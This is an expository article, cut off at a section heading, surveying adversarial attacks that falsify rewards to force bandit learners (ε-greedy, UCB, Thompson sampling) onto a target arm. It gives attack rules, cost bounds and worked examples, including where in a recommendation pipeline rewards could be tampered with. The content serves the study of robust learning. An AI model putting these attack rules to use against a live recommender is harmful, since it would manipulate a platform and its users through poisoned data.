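# Adversarial attacks on multi-armed bandit algorithms: how an attacker forces a target arm, and at what cost

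## The learner, the attacker and how an attack is scored

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a random payoff from it, without finding out what the others would have paid. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler facing a row of them can learn which pays best only by playing machines that may turn out to be poor. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the subject to a 1933 paper by William Thompson on clinical trials, where the options are treatments and each round treats one patient. Bandit algorithms now choose advertisements and web-page designs, among other uses.

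An adversarial attack on a bandit algorithm changes the payoffs before the algorithm receives them. The algorithm still works as designed, but it learns from false payoffs, which the attacker picks to make it settle on the option the attacker wants. The mathematical literature on these attacks is about how little the attacker has to change.

### A news site as a bandit problem

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news site as one of its opening examples. When a visitor arrives, the site picks an article to display, and the visitor either clicks on it or does not. Each article is an arm, and displaying it is a pull. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The learner is the algorithm that picks the articles. It chooses one of K arms in each of T rounds, where T is the horizon.

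Every arm i has a fixed mean reward μᵢ, which the learner does not know. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats the Yahoo front page as a bandit problem in which each arm is an article and its mean reward is the article's click-through rate. The paper's algorithm also uses information about each visitor, which makes it a contextual bandit, whereas the basic problem treats all visitors alike. Suppose the site has two articles, and visitors click on article A 5% of the time and on article B 4% of the time. The gap between their mean rewards, written Δ, is 0.01.

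A single click says almost nothing about a gap of that size, so the learner has to average, and the theory needs some limit on how wildly rewards can vary. The usual one is that rewards are sub-Gaussian with noise level σ, meaning that for every number λ

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2),

where X is a reward and μ its mean. In words, extreme rewards are no more likely than they would be under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It follows that the average of N pulls misses the true mean by η or more with probability at most 2·exp(−Nη²/2σ²). Any reward between 0 and 1, a click included, satisfies the condition with σ = 1/2.

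Regret measures how well the learner does. It is the true reward lost by comparison with always pulling the best arm. If Nᵢ(T) is the number of pulls of arm i in T rounds and Δᵢ is the gap between the best arm and arm i, then

regret = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)].

Strictly, this is "pseudo-regret", because it compares means and ignores the randomness of individual draws. Each time the learner displays article B, the site loses a hundredth of a click on average, so the regret is 0.01 times the number of displays of B.

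A good learner keeps that count to the order of log T. If it wrongly gives up on the best arm, it can lose Δ in every remaining round, up to ΔT in all, so it should keep the probability of that mistake to about 1/T. By the inequality above, this takes a number of pulls proportional to σ² log T/Δ². Each of those pulls loses Δ, so the total loss from one inferior arm is proportional to σ² log T/Δ.

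No learner can do better than this order on every problem. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that any learner with consistently low regret must keep trying inferior arms at a logarithmic rate, and they found the constant for that rate. If article B has a click rate of 4% and the other article 5%, their formula gives, to leading order, about 12,000 displays of B among the first million visitors, a loss of roughly 120 clicks. Among the first ten million visitors, it gives about 14,000 displays and a loss of roughly 140 clicks.

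### How three learners choose

Three learners recur in the work on attacks. They differ in how they divide their pulls between exploring (trying arms to learn about them) and exploiting (pulling the arm that looks best so far).

**ε-greedy** separates exploration from exploitation. After pulling each arm once, it pulls a random arm with probability εₜ in each round t, and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average so far. A constant εₜ would give regret proportional to T, because the share of random pulls would never fall. The standard remedy is εₜ = cK/t, capped at 1, for some constant c. The random pulls then add up to about cK log T, or c log T for each arm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey gives the guarantee for c a little above 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other. For the two articles, c is about 10,000, so the site picks at random for its first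 20,000 visitors and for roughly 98,000 of the first million. About half of those random picks fall on B. Because random picks ignore past results, a site with more articles would show a hopeless one at random as often as a near-winner.

**UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, has no separate exploring rounds. After one pull of each arm, it pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward + 3σ√(log t / N),

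where N is the number of times it has pulled that arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner pulls the arm and creeps up, very slowly, while the learner leaves the arm alone. An arm with a poor average thus gets another pull whenever its bonus has grown enough to make up the difference. (This is the version that the attack literature uses. It comes from a general recipe in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi with one parameter set to 4.5, and the factor 3 is the square root of twice that.)

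UCB keeps the scores of all arms roughly level, which determines how it divides the pulls. Ignoring noise, the two articles tie when B's bonus exceeds A's by 0.01. With σ = 1/2, this happens when B has had about 122,000 of the first million displays, or about 255,000 of the first ten million. Both counts are well above the Lai and Robbins minimum, mostly because the bonus allows for rewards much noisier than clicks at a 5% rate. Still, B's share of the traffic falls from 12% to 2.5%, and it keeps falling.

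**Thompson sampling**, the rule from the 1933 paper, uses the learner's uncertainty to explore. The learner holds a probability distribution over each arm's mean. In every round it draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For clicks, it can start by treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 4 clicks in 100 displays, its distribution for an article's click rate has a mean of 4.9% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, so a draw of 7% is common and the article will often win a round. After 400 clicks in 10,000 displays, the standard deviation is 0.2 points, and the article usually wins only if no rival is clearly better. Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal first proved in 2012 that Thompson sampling has logarithmic regret.

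These learners perform well because they rarely pull inferior arms, but this also makes them vulnerable. A learner that pulls an inferior arm only about log T times rejects it based on about log T observations, so an attacker who can falsify that few observations may be able to make the learner reject the best arm instead. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) make this point in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* about UCB and a close relative, which base most of their decisions on a short early phase.

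### The attack, round by round

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun et al., 2018) began the study of such attacks by placing an attacker between the learner and the source of its rewards. Each round runs as follows.

1. The learner pulls an arm.
2. The world draws the true reward r⁰ of that arm.
3. The attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and sees r⁰, then picks a number α. In a round that the attacker leaves alone, α is zero.
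4. The learner receives r⁰ − α and updates on it as if it were genuine.

The attacker's target arm is by convention arm K, and it is not the best arm. On the news site, it is article B. Neither the attacker nor the learner knows the true means, so the attacker has to estimate them from the rewards it observes. Jun and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty, because an attacker who knew the means could calculate in advance how much to subtract from the rewards of each non-target arm. They do assume that the attacker knows σ. The learner does not know that an attacker exists.

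An attack is scored by its cost and by the number of times the learner pulls the target arm. The cost is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|αₜ|, over all T rounds. An attack succeeds if the target gets T − o(T) pulls and the cost is o(T), where o(T) is any quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of T as T grows. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) states both conditions in its summary of the standard model. An attacker who gets B displayed to 99% of visitors forever fails by this standard, because the other 1% remains a constant fraction of T.

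The condition on cost also rules out promoting article B by inflating its own rewards. Suppose the attacker adds 0.02 at every display, which raises B's apparent rate from 4% to 6%. If the attack works, the site displays B almost every time, so the attacker adds 0.02 in almost every round and the cost grows in proportion to T. Jun and colleagues reject promotion for this reason and reduce the rewards of the other arms instead. Once the learner rates those arms below B, it seldom pulls them, so the attacker seldom has to change a reward.

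A successful attack gives the site regret proportional to T. The site shows B nearly all the time and loses about 10,000 clicks per million visitors, while the attacker's cost per lost click tends to zero as T grows. The definition's weakness is that it describes only a limit. Whether the attacker's cost is small after a hundred thousand rounds depends on constants that the notation o(T) hides.

### Where in a real system

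Zeng and colleagues object that the protocol gives the attacker too much power. They argue that nobody outside a recommendation platform can overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers round after round, and that a change of unlimited size could produce a rating the platform would reject, such as minus 40 stars. They add that the protocol is too strict in one respect, because a person with fake accounts can review any restaurant, not only those the system has just recommended.

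These objections count against an attacker who poses as a customer, but less so against one inside the data pipeline, where Jun and colleagues place theirs. In large systems, separate components choose the arm, collect the reward and update the learner. Jun and colleagues say an attacker could tamper with the data when the system joins a reward to the record of the choice that earned it, or when it sends the joined records to the module that updates the learner's policy.

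One such system is the Decision Service, which Agarwal, Bird and colleagues built at Microsoft and ran on the news portal MSN (*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, 2016). It logs each decision as it makes it, but the click arrives seconds to days later, often from a separate subsystem. The logger matches the click to the stored decision, holds all records for the same length of time so that quick clicks do not bias the learner, and then releases them for learning. Anyone who could write to the data at the matching step would see the chosen article and the true reward before the learner did, which is the access that the protocol assumes. Agarwal and colleagues were concerned with errors in this pipeline rather than sabotage, but they remark that machine-learning theory "simply assumes correct data is provided as input".

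### When the changes come before the choice

In the same year as Jun and colleagues, and independently of them, Lykouris and colleagues proposed a different protocol. They were interested in defending against data that are mostly honest but include some fraud, such as a bot that runs searches to bring up a competitor's advertisement and then never clicks on it. In each round, the learner first sets a probability for each arm, and the environment generates a reward for every arm. The adversary, who knows those rewards, the probabilities and the whole history, may then change any of the rewards within the range 0 to 1. The learner draws its arm only after this, and sees that arm's altered reward.

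In the corruption model, the adversary fixes its changes to the rewards before anyone knows which arm the learner will pull. Some papers call this adversary weak or medium. Jun and colleagues use the attack model, in which the attacker acts after seeing the pull. This attacker is known as the strong adversary.

The two models also count cost differently. The attack model charges for the change to the reward that the learner receives. The corruption model charges, in each round, for the largest change to any arm, whether or not the learner pulls that arm, and adds these amounts up:

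Σₜ maxᵢ |change to the reward of arm i in round t| ≤ C.

The effect on the totals can be large. Suppose an attacker of the ε-greedy news site subtracts 0.02 from A's rewards to make it look like a 3% article. The site shows A about 49,000 times in the first million rounds, almost always as a random pick once B is ahead, so the attack cost is about 980. In the corruption model, the attacker cannot tell which rounds those will be, so it must lower A's reward in every round, and the attack cost is 20,000. Over ten million rounds, the costs are about 1,400 and 200,000, because the first grows with log T and the second with T. The same budget C therefore allows different attacks in the two models, so applying a learner's guarantee from one model to the other requires checking which cost it refers to.

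All of this depends on whether the learner randomises its choices. UCB does not, and its past data determine its next pull, so an adversary in the corruption model can predict the arm and alter only that arm's reward, by the same amount as an attacker in the attack model would. Lykouris and colleagues say this is why deterministic learners do badly against an adaptive adversary, and their proposed algorithm randomises.

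A smaller difference is that Lykouris and colleagues compute regret from the altered rewards, whereas work on attacks usually uses the true rewards. The two figures can differ by at most 2C, because the alterations change the learner's total reward and the best arm's total reward by at most C each.

### Changing stored data

In both models, the adversary acts while the learner is learning. But many systems train on a log of past choices and rewards, and an attacker who can reach that log can alter it without time pressure and with all the data in view. Jun and colleagues call the first kind of attack online and the second offline. An online attacker must commit to each change before knowing what comes next but can correct course later, while an offline attacker has only one opportunity to alter the data. If the learner then collects genuine rewards, they gradually dilute the effect of the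 altered data.

In the older version of the offline attack, the attacker changes the rewards in a fixed set of records, and the learner then trains on the result. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies a version closer to fake reviewing. The attacker leaves the genuine records alone and adds invented ones before the site goes live, each with a reward that the system would accept as valid, and can do nothing afterwards. The cost is the number of invented records, so an invented click on B or non-click on A adds 1, however far it lies from the article's true rate. This count is not interchangeable with a sum of changes to rewards.

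Altering a reward changes only an arm's average, but inventing a record also raises N, the number of times the arm has been pulled. Under UCB a higher N means a smaller bonus, so a batch of invented non-clicks on article A lowers its score by reducing both its average and the bonus that would otherwise have led the learner to try A again.

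## How an attacker steers ε-greedy and UCB with few altered rewards

The attacks that Jun and colleagues published in 2018 imitate an attacker who knows every arm's true mean. That attacker has an easy job. It picks a small margin m, and whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, it subtracts

Δᵢ + m, where Δᵢ = μᵢ − μ_K,

or nothing if arm i is already at least m worse than the target. It leaves the target's own rewards alone. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack.

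To the learner, this is an ordinary bandit problem with genuine noise and fixed means, in which the target is the best arm by at least m. Guarantees proved for the learner on unaltered rewards therefore still hold, with the target as the best arm. A learner with logarithmic regret pulls every other arm only about log T times. The attacker alters rewards only on those pulls, so the total attack cost is also of order log T.

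The constants come from the analysis of bandits without an attacker. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) showed that, for rewards between 0 and 1, its version of UCB pulls an inferior arm on average at most 8 log T/Δ² times plus a constant below 5, where Δ is the gap between that arm and the best one. For the version with the bonus 3σ√(log t/N), the general theorem of Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi gives 36σ² log T/Δ² to leading order. Under attack, the relevant gap is the one the attacker has created, so m replaces Δ for any arm that started out better than the target.

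The attack cost therefore depends heavily on m. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) simulates attacks on a problem with two arms, whose means are 1 and 0, with σ = 0.1 and T = 100,000. The target is the arm with mean 0. The rest of this section uses this problem for its arithmetic. (Its rewards can take any value, unlike clicks, and the attacks below depend on that.) If we ignore noise, UCB stops pulling the better arm once that arm's bonus exceeds the target's by less than m. With m = 0.1, this takes 98 pulls, and the attacker changes the reward by 1.1 on each, for a total cost of about 108. With m = 0.01, the change per pull falls to 1.01, but UCB pulls the better arm about 5,840 times, so the total cost rises to about 5,900.

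ε-greedy is different, because its random picks ignore the averages. A thin margin does not make it explore more. The margin only has to be wide enough for the averages to come out in the right order.

### Why raising the target costs so much more

If the attacker inflates the target arm's rewards round after round, the total change to the rewards is proportional to T. A single enormous bonus at the start, which is possible when rewards are unbounded, is no better.

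Suppose the attacker adds a total of S to the target's rewards and alters nothing else. After N_K pulls, the target's average reward is about μ_K + S/N_K. To beat an untouched arm whose mean is higher by Δ, the attacker needs S/N_K to be about Δ. This must still hold late in the run, when a successful attack has brought N_K close to T, so S must be about ΔT however the attacker spreads it. In the example, S is roughly 100,000, whereas lowering the other arm's rewards with a margin of 0.1 takes a total change of 108.

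Lowering the rewards of non-target arms has a longer-lasting effect than raising the target's, because the learner averages each arm's rewards. Each further pull of the target dilutes whatever the attacker added. Once the learner stops pulling a non-target arm, it collects no unaltered rewards to correct that arm's lowered average. Lowering rewards is no longer enough when rewards have a minimum and the target's mean is close to it. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues analyse this case for attacks that use invented records.

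### Subtracting a constant

An attacker who doesn't know the arms' mean rewards cannot compute Δᵢ, the gap in mean reward between non-target arm i and the target. The crudest workaround is to guess one number A and subtract it from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues prove that, against a learner with logarithmic regret, this succeeds if and only if A exceeds the largest Δᵢ.

Guessing A slightly too low is far worse for the attacker than guessing it too high. In the example, A = 1.2 lowers the better arm's apparent mean to −0.2. If we ignore noise, UCB pulls that arm 26 times, and the attack costs about 31. With A = 0.8, the arm's apparent mean is 0.2, still above the target's 0. The learner keeps pulling it in almost every round, and the attacker subtracts 0.8 each time, for a total cost close to 80,000, without changing the learner's preference.

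Liu and Shroff allow a separate constant for each arm. The condition is then that each constant exceeds that arm's gap, so the attacker needs an upper bound on every gap instead of one bound on the largest. Jun and colleagues also object that a single constant is wasteful. If one rival is better than the target by 1 and another by 0.1, an attacker using one constant has to subtract more than 1 from both. The objection is fair for ε-greedy, because the learner's exploration rate fixes the number of pulls and subtracting more than necessary on each one gains nothing. It is less clear for UCB. Subtracting 1.2 from the second rival puts it 1.1 below the target, and with this noise level and horizon UCB then drops it after a single pull. Subtracting 0.2 would change each reward less, but UCB would pull the arm 98 times, for a total change of about 20.

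### How wrong an average can be

The attacker can still estimate the means by averaging each arm's true rewards, while the learner's averages include the altered rewards. The attacker needs a bound on the error of its estimates that holds for all arms and all rounds at once, because it relies on that bound every time it acts.

Jun and colleagues get one from the sub-Gaussian bound on the probability of an error of η or more, 2·exp(−Nη²/2σ²). The attacker chooses a total failure probability δ and shares it out, allotting 6δ/(π²KN²) to each arm and each number of pulls N. The shares shrink fast enough to add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Setting the bound equal to this share and solving for η gives the confidence width

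β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · log(π²KN²/3δ) ).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of each arm's unaltered rewards stays within β(N) of the arm's true mean throughout the run, where N is the number of times that arm has been pulled so far. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β(N) is 0.31 after one pull, 0.053 after 100 and 0.0024 after 100,000. The proofs below use the fact that β(N) decreases with every pull as long as δ is at most 1/2.

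### The rule for altering rewards

After every pull of a non-target arm, the attacker forces the learner's average for that arm down to a ceiling L or below it. Against ε-greedy the ceiling is

L = (target's average) − 2β(N_K),

and against UCB it is lower by a further margin Δ₀ that the attacker chooses:

L = (target's average) − 2β(N_K) − Δ₀.

The target's average is honest, since the attacker never alters the target's rewards. To find the change α, let N be the number of pulls of arm i including the current one, μ̂ᵢ the learner's average for arm i before this pull, with earlier alterations already in it, and r⁰ the true reward that has just arrived. Then

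α = max{ 0, (N − 1)·μ̂ᵢ + r⁰ − N·L }.

The first two terms are the total reward the learner would record for arm i if the attacker did nothing this round. N·L is the largest total the attacker allows. The attacker subtracts any excess from the round's reward and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Besides σ, the attacker has to know the number of arms, K. It does not need to know the horizon or the exploration rate of ε-greedy, although that rate affects how much it must alter the rewards in total. Against UCB, it starts only after the first K rounds. For ε-greedy, Jun and colleagues assume for convenience that the learner pulls the target arm first, so that the target has an average reward from the second round on.

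### Why the target stays ahead of ε-greedy

Against ε-greedy, the attacker wants the target to have the highest average at all times. It can do nothing about the random rounds.

After the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker's rule puts that arm's average at least 2β(N_K) below the target's. Arm i's average then stays fixed until its next pull, so it can catch up only if the target's average falls. The target's average was at most μ_K + β(N_K) at the time of the alteration. After more pulls of the target, it is at least μ_K minus a width no larger than that same β(N_K). It has therefore fallen by less than 2β(N_K), and arm i is still behind.

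If the learner explores arm i again, the attacker applies the rule again and restores the distance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the averages stay within their widths, and the learner then pulls the target in every exploitation round. No attacker who can only alter rewards could do better, because exploratory picks do not depend on rewards.

### Why UCB comes back so rarely

A higher average is not enough against UCB, because of the bonus. The extra margin Δ₀ is there to offset it.

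Suppose UCB pulls arm i in round t, and that the attacker had already begun its alterations when the learner last pulled the arm. At that earlier pull, the attacker left the arm's average at least 2β(N_K) + Δ₀ below the target's. By the argument just given, the target's average has since lost less than 2β(N_K), so arm i is still behind by at least Δ₀. UCB can prefer it only if the difference in bonuses makes up for this:

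3σ√(log t/N) − 3σ√(log t/N_K) ≥ Δ₀,

where N is the number of pulls of arm i before round t. Dropping the second term, which only helps the attacker, and solving for N gives

N < 9σ² log t/Δ₀².

Once arm i has had that many pulls, it cannot win another round until log t has grown. The theorem of Jun and colleagues allows each non-target arm at most 2 + 9σ² log T/Δ₀² pulls in T rounds. (Their proof gives a count smaller by one whenever the arm has more than two pulls.)

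The inequality can be rearranged to bound how soon UCB will pull a suppressed arm again. Zeng and colleagues state this as a separate lemma in their 2025 paper on injecting fake data. After N pulls of the arm, UCB does not pull it again until at least round exp(NΔ₀²/9σ²). Each further pull raises this bound by about 12% when Δ₀ = σ, and multiplies it by e, or about 2.7, when Δ₀ = 3σ.

### What the attacks cost

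The changes to one arm add up neatly. Each time the attacker alters a reward, it brings the learner's total for that arm to exactly N·L, so the sum of everything it has removed so far is

N · (honest average of arm i − L).

The honest average is at most Δᵢ + β(N) + β(N_K) above the target's average, and the ceiling lies a further 2β(N_K) + Δ₀ below. The attacker's total for arm i is therefore less than

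N · (Δᵢ + Δ₀ + β(N) + 3β(N_K)),

with Δ₀ = 0 for ε-greedy and Δᵢ counted as zero if the arm is worse than the target. Per pull, the attacker pays little more than an attacker who knew the means, and what it pays extra for uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. All that remains is to count the pulls.

For ε-greedy the exploration schedule does the counting. Let x = Σεₜ/K be the expected number of random picks of any one arm. Except with probability δ, each non-target arm gets fewer than x + √(3x log(K/δ)) pulls once the learner has explored enough for the estimate to apply. If εₜ = cK/t, then x is about c log T. For fixed c and δ, and ignoring factors of log log T, the attack cost is of order

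(Σᵢ Δᵢ) log T + σK√(log T).

Noise affects only the second term, which grows more slowly. Jun and colleagues therefore conclude that the gaps determine the attack cost over a long enough run, however noisy the rewards are.

For UCB, the pull count depends on Δ₀, and so does the cost. An attacker who does not know the horizon can set Δ₀ equal to σ, or to some fixed multiple of it. The cost is then of order

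(Σᵢ Δᵢ) log T + σK log T,

slightly worse than for ε-greedy. An attacker who knows T can set Δ₀ in proportion to σ√(log T). The pull count then stops growing with T, and so does the part of the cost that comes from the gaps. What grows is a term of order σK√(log T). Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker could match this without knowing T. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, later showed that it can, up to factors of log log T.

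An attacker using the larger margin does better than even one who knows the means but keeps m small and fixed. Jun and colleagues describe this as an advantage of attacks designed for a particular learner. The advantage is limited, because their supplement shows that an attacker who knows the means can reach the same √(log T) order by letting m grow with the horizon.

### ε-greedy in numbers

In the two-arm problem, if ε-greedy explores with probability 1/t in round t, it explores about 12 times over 100,000 rounds (the probabilities sum to 12.1), and about six of those rounds fall on the better arm. The attacker has to cancel a reward near 1 each time, so the changes to the rewards total a little over 6 in a typical run. The learner spends nearly all its other rounds on an arm that yields 0 instead of 1, and loses close to 100,000 in reward.

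The guarantee is looser because it allows for an unlucky run of exploration as well as for noise. With probability at least 90%, the algorithm pulls the target arm at least 99,976 times and the better arm at most 14 times, and the attack cost is at most 16. The remaining 10% comes from allowing a failure probability of δ = 0.05 for the averages and another 0.05 for the random picks.

More exploration raises the attack cost. At an exploration rate of 10/t, capped at 1, the learner would pull the better arm about 51 times, and the cost would rise to about 51. But the extra exploration also lowers the learner's expected reward when no one attacks, because half of its exploratory rounds go to the worse arm.

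### UCB in numbers

For UCB, with δ = 0.05 again, the theorem gives the following upper limits. They hold together with probability at least 95%.

| Margin Δ₀ | Pulls of the better arm | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (= σ) | 106 | 138 |
| 0.3 (= 3σ) | 14 | 24 |
| 1.02 (= 3σ√(log T)) | 3 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 8.9 |

A larger Δ₀ lowers the attack cost mostly by reducing the number of pulls. At Δ₀ = 3σ√(log T), the term 9σ² log T/Δ₀² is exactly 1, so hardly any pulls are left to avoid, and a still larger margin mainly increases the attack cost per pull. The horizon has little effect on the cost limit for either choice of Δ₀. Going from a hundred thousand rounds to ten billion raises the limit of 138 to about 262, and raises the limit of 8.7 to 9.9 when Δ₀ is adjusted to the new horizon.

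In an example run without noise, UCB pulls each arm once in the first two rounds and records averages of 1 for the better arm and 0 for the target. In round 3 it pulls the better arm again, and the attacker makes its first change. UCB has pulled the target only once, so the safety distance 2β(1) is wide, at 0.62. With Δ₀ = σ, the ceiling on the better arm's average is −0.72. To bring the average of that arm's two rewards down to the ceiling, the attacker subtracts 3.45 from the second, and the learner receives −2.45 instead of 1.

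UCB now does not pull the better, non-target arm again until about round 129,000, which is after the horizon. The attack required two pulls of that arm and had a total cost of 3.45, a small fraction of the theorem's bound of 138.

The cost stays this low only if the horizon ends before UCB returns to the better arm. When UCB does return, the attacker knows the target's mean almost exactly, so the safety distance is close to zero and the ceiling has risen to −0.10. The attack rule now requires only a shallow cut, and the deep early cut no longer keeps UCB away. The arm's average settles near −0.10, but its bonus is still about 0.5 because it has been pulled so few times. UCB therefore pulls it about 90 times in a row until the bonus has shrunk, and each pull adds about 1.1 to the attack cost. The total jumps from 3.45 to about 103 and reaches about 130 by round one million. Zuo measured an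 average of 129.4 for this attack on the same two arms over that horizon.

Noise in the rewards changes when the burst occurs. For example, if the target arm's first reward is 0.1 above its mean, the ceiling in round 3 is also 0.1 higher, and the learner returns around round 7,800. The burst occurs within the first 100,000 rounds in slightly under half of runs. The theorem's figure of 138 therefore looks far too pessimistic for some runs but about right for others.

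With Δ₀ = 3σ√(log T), the ceiling in round 3 is −1.64. The attacker subtracts 5.29, which is 1.84 more than with the smaller margin, and the learner receives −4.29. Without noise, UCB would not try the better arm again before about round 10²⁶.

### Why one large early change is cheaper

The comparison does not depend on the details of the 2018 rule. Suppose the attacker wants UCB to ignore an arm until round T after N pulls of it. By then the target's bonus is negligible, so the arm's average must lie below the target's by at least the arm's own bonus, 3σ√(log T/N). The attacker also has to remove the original gap Δ. Over N pulls that makes

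N · (Δ + 3σ√(log T/N)) = NΔ + 3σ√(N log T).

Both terms grow with N. In the example, the attacker must deduct a total of 2.0 if it can finish after one pull, 3.4 after two, 13 after ten and 110 after a hundred. The deduction per pull falls from 2.0 to 1.1 but never below the gap of 1, and the attacker makes it a hundred times instead of once. Zuo likewise concludes from a similar estimate that an attacker who wants a small total should keep the number of non-target pulls as low as possible.

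Two features of UCB explain the formula. First, UCB estimates an arm's value by the plain average of its rewards, so one reward of −4.29 lowers the estimate as much as dozens of slightly poor ones. Second, UCB waits longer to pull an arm again when its average is low, so a large early change also prevents pulls whose unaltered rewards the attacker would have had to cancel. Many small changes lack this second benefit because, after each one, the arm still scores high enough for UCB to pull it again.

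ε-greedy does not offer it at all. However bad the better arm looks after round 2, the learner will still pick it at random about half a dozen times, and each time a reward near 1 arrives and pushes the average up. An attacker can pay in advance by driving the average far below the target's, but by the last exploratory pull it must have removed about Δ for every pull made. The bill follows the exploration schedule, and so grows with log T.

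The large early change works only if the system accepts the altered reward. A reward of −4.29 from an arm with mean 1 and noise level 0.1 is more than fifty noise levels from the mean, and a simple check on incoming data would catch it. A site that records clicks could not record such a reward at all. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that they do not bound the changes and that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis. A cap on the size of each change makes attacking UCB especially difficult because the attacker must spread its deduction over more pulls. If the cap is below the gap Δ, subtraction alone cannot keep the target ahead permanently.

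## The least an attack must cost against UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy

Even an attacker who knows the mean rewards and the horizon must change the rewards by a total of order √(log T) to steer UCB toward a target arm. Zuo proved this lower bound and found an attack that comes close to it without knowing the means or the horizon. Jun and colleagues had left both questions open in 2018, along with how to attack Thompson sampling. Zuo posted a first version of the work in 2020. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2023) still reported results only for UCB, and the version published in 2024 added Thompson sampling and ε-greedy.

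### A margin that grows with every pull

The 2018 attack on UCB keeps each non-target arm's average below the target's by a fixed margin Δ₀ on top of the safety distance 2β(N_K). Zuo replaces the fixed margin with one that depends on N, the number of times the learner has pulled that arm, counting the current pull. The new ceiling on the arm's average is

L = (target's average) − 2β(N_K) − 3σ·exp(N).

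The attacker applies it from the arm's first pull onwards, whereas the 2018 attacker waits until the learner has pulled every arm once. (Zuo assumes for convenience that the learner pulls the target in round 1.)

The factor 3σ is there because UCB's bonus is 3σ√(log t/N). By the argument from the 2018 attack, the arm stays at least 3σ·exp(N) behind the target until its next pull, however the target's average moves. UCB can return to it only when the bonus has made up that distance, which requires

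log t ≥ N·exp(2N).

UCB can return to a non-target arm no earlier than around round 1,600 after one pull, and around round 10⁴⁷ after two. Zuo's proof drops the factor N on the right, which gives a slightly weaker but simpler guarantee that in T rounds, UCB pulls each non-target arm at most ½ log log T times, rounded up. This limit is two pulls for both 100,000 rounds and 10²³ rounds.

To find the cost, let N be the arm's final number of pulls. As with the 2018 attack, everything the attacker has removed from the arm's rewards adds up to less than

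N·(Δᵢ + β(N) + 3β(N_K) + 3σ·exp(N)),

where Δᵢ is the amount by which the arm's mean exceeds the target's, or zero if it doesn't. Since N is at most ½ log log T + 1, the exponential is at most e·√(log T). Adding up the arms gives a total attack cost of order

Kσ√(log T) + Σᵢ Δᵢ,

apart from factors of log log T. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every horizon at once, so the attacker never has to decide in advance how long the attack will last.

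Other growth rates do worse. With a constant margin, the number of pulls and the cost both grow like log T. A margin proportional to N reduces the cost to order (log T)^(2/3), and a margin proportional to Nᵖ reduces it to (log T)^((1+p)/(1+2p)), which approaches the square root as p increases. If the margin grows much faster than exponentially, one extra pull could raise it from slightly too small to far larger than the horizon requires. With exponential growth, each pull multiplies the margin by e, so the attacker overshoots by a bounded factor.

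In the two-arm problem from the previous section (means 1 and 0, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05), if we ignore noise, the attacker subtracts 2.44 from the better arm's first reward: 1 to cancel the gap, 0.62 for the safety distance and 0.82 for the margin. UCB then doesn't pull that arm again until about round 10¹⁰. With noise, the cost stays below about 7 with probability at least 95%, for any horizon up to 10⁴⁷. The corresponding bound for the 2018 attack with Δ₀ = σ was 138 at 100,000 rounds and grew with the horizon.

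### Thompson sampling

Zuo's version of Thompson sampling pulls each arm once, and from then on draws a value for each arm from a normal distribution centred on its average, with variance 1/N. It pulls the arm with the highest draw. (The version for clicks described earlier uses a different distribution, and Zuo's theorems do not cover it.)

Thompson sampling makes a new random draw for every arm in every round, so the attacker must guard against a lucky draw for a non-target arm rather than outweigh a bonus. The most extreme of T draws from a normal distribution typically lies about √(2 log T) standard deviations from the mean, so √(log T) appears again.

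The proof makes this precise with a width

ζ(t) = √(2 log(π²Kt²/3δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every draw in every round t lies within ζ(t) of its arm's average. A non-target arm whose average is at least 2ζ(t) below the target's therefore cannot win the round. The attacker doesn't know how large t will become, so it again lets the margin grow with N:

L = (target's average) − 2β(N_K) − 4·exp(N) − √(8 log(π²K/3δ)).

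The last two terms together cover 2ζ(t) as soon as exp(N) reaches √(log t). Each non-target arm gets at most ½ log log T pulls, rounded up, as under UCB. The attack cost is of order

K√(log T) + Σᵢ Δᵢ + K(σ + 1)√(log(π²K/3δ)),

again apart from log log factors. The guarantee has probability 1 − 2δ, because both the rewards and the learner's draws have to behave.

The noise level σ no longer multiplies √(log T). Zuo concludes that noisier rewards should raise the cost of attacking UCB faster than the cost of attacking Thompson sampling. With two arms and δ = 0.05, the first deduction is Δ + 14.4σ against UCB and Δ + 17.1 + 6.2σ against Thompson sampling, so UCB is cheaper to attack until σ reaches about 2. (The cost proof prints smaller constants, 2.9 and 2 where the attack has 4 and √8. These come close to the costs that Zuo measured in simulations, and they move the crossover to about 1.5.)

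The difference arises because this learner explores by drawing samples with variance 1/N, regardless of the reward noise. If the variance were σ²/N, the factor σ would return.

### The last round in which UCB pulls the target

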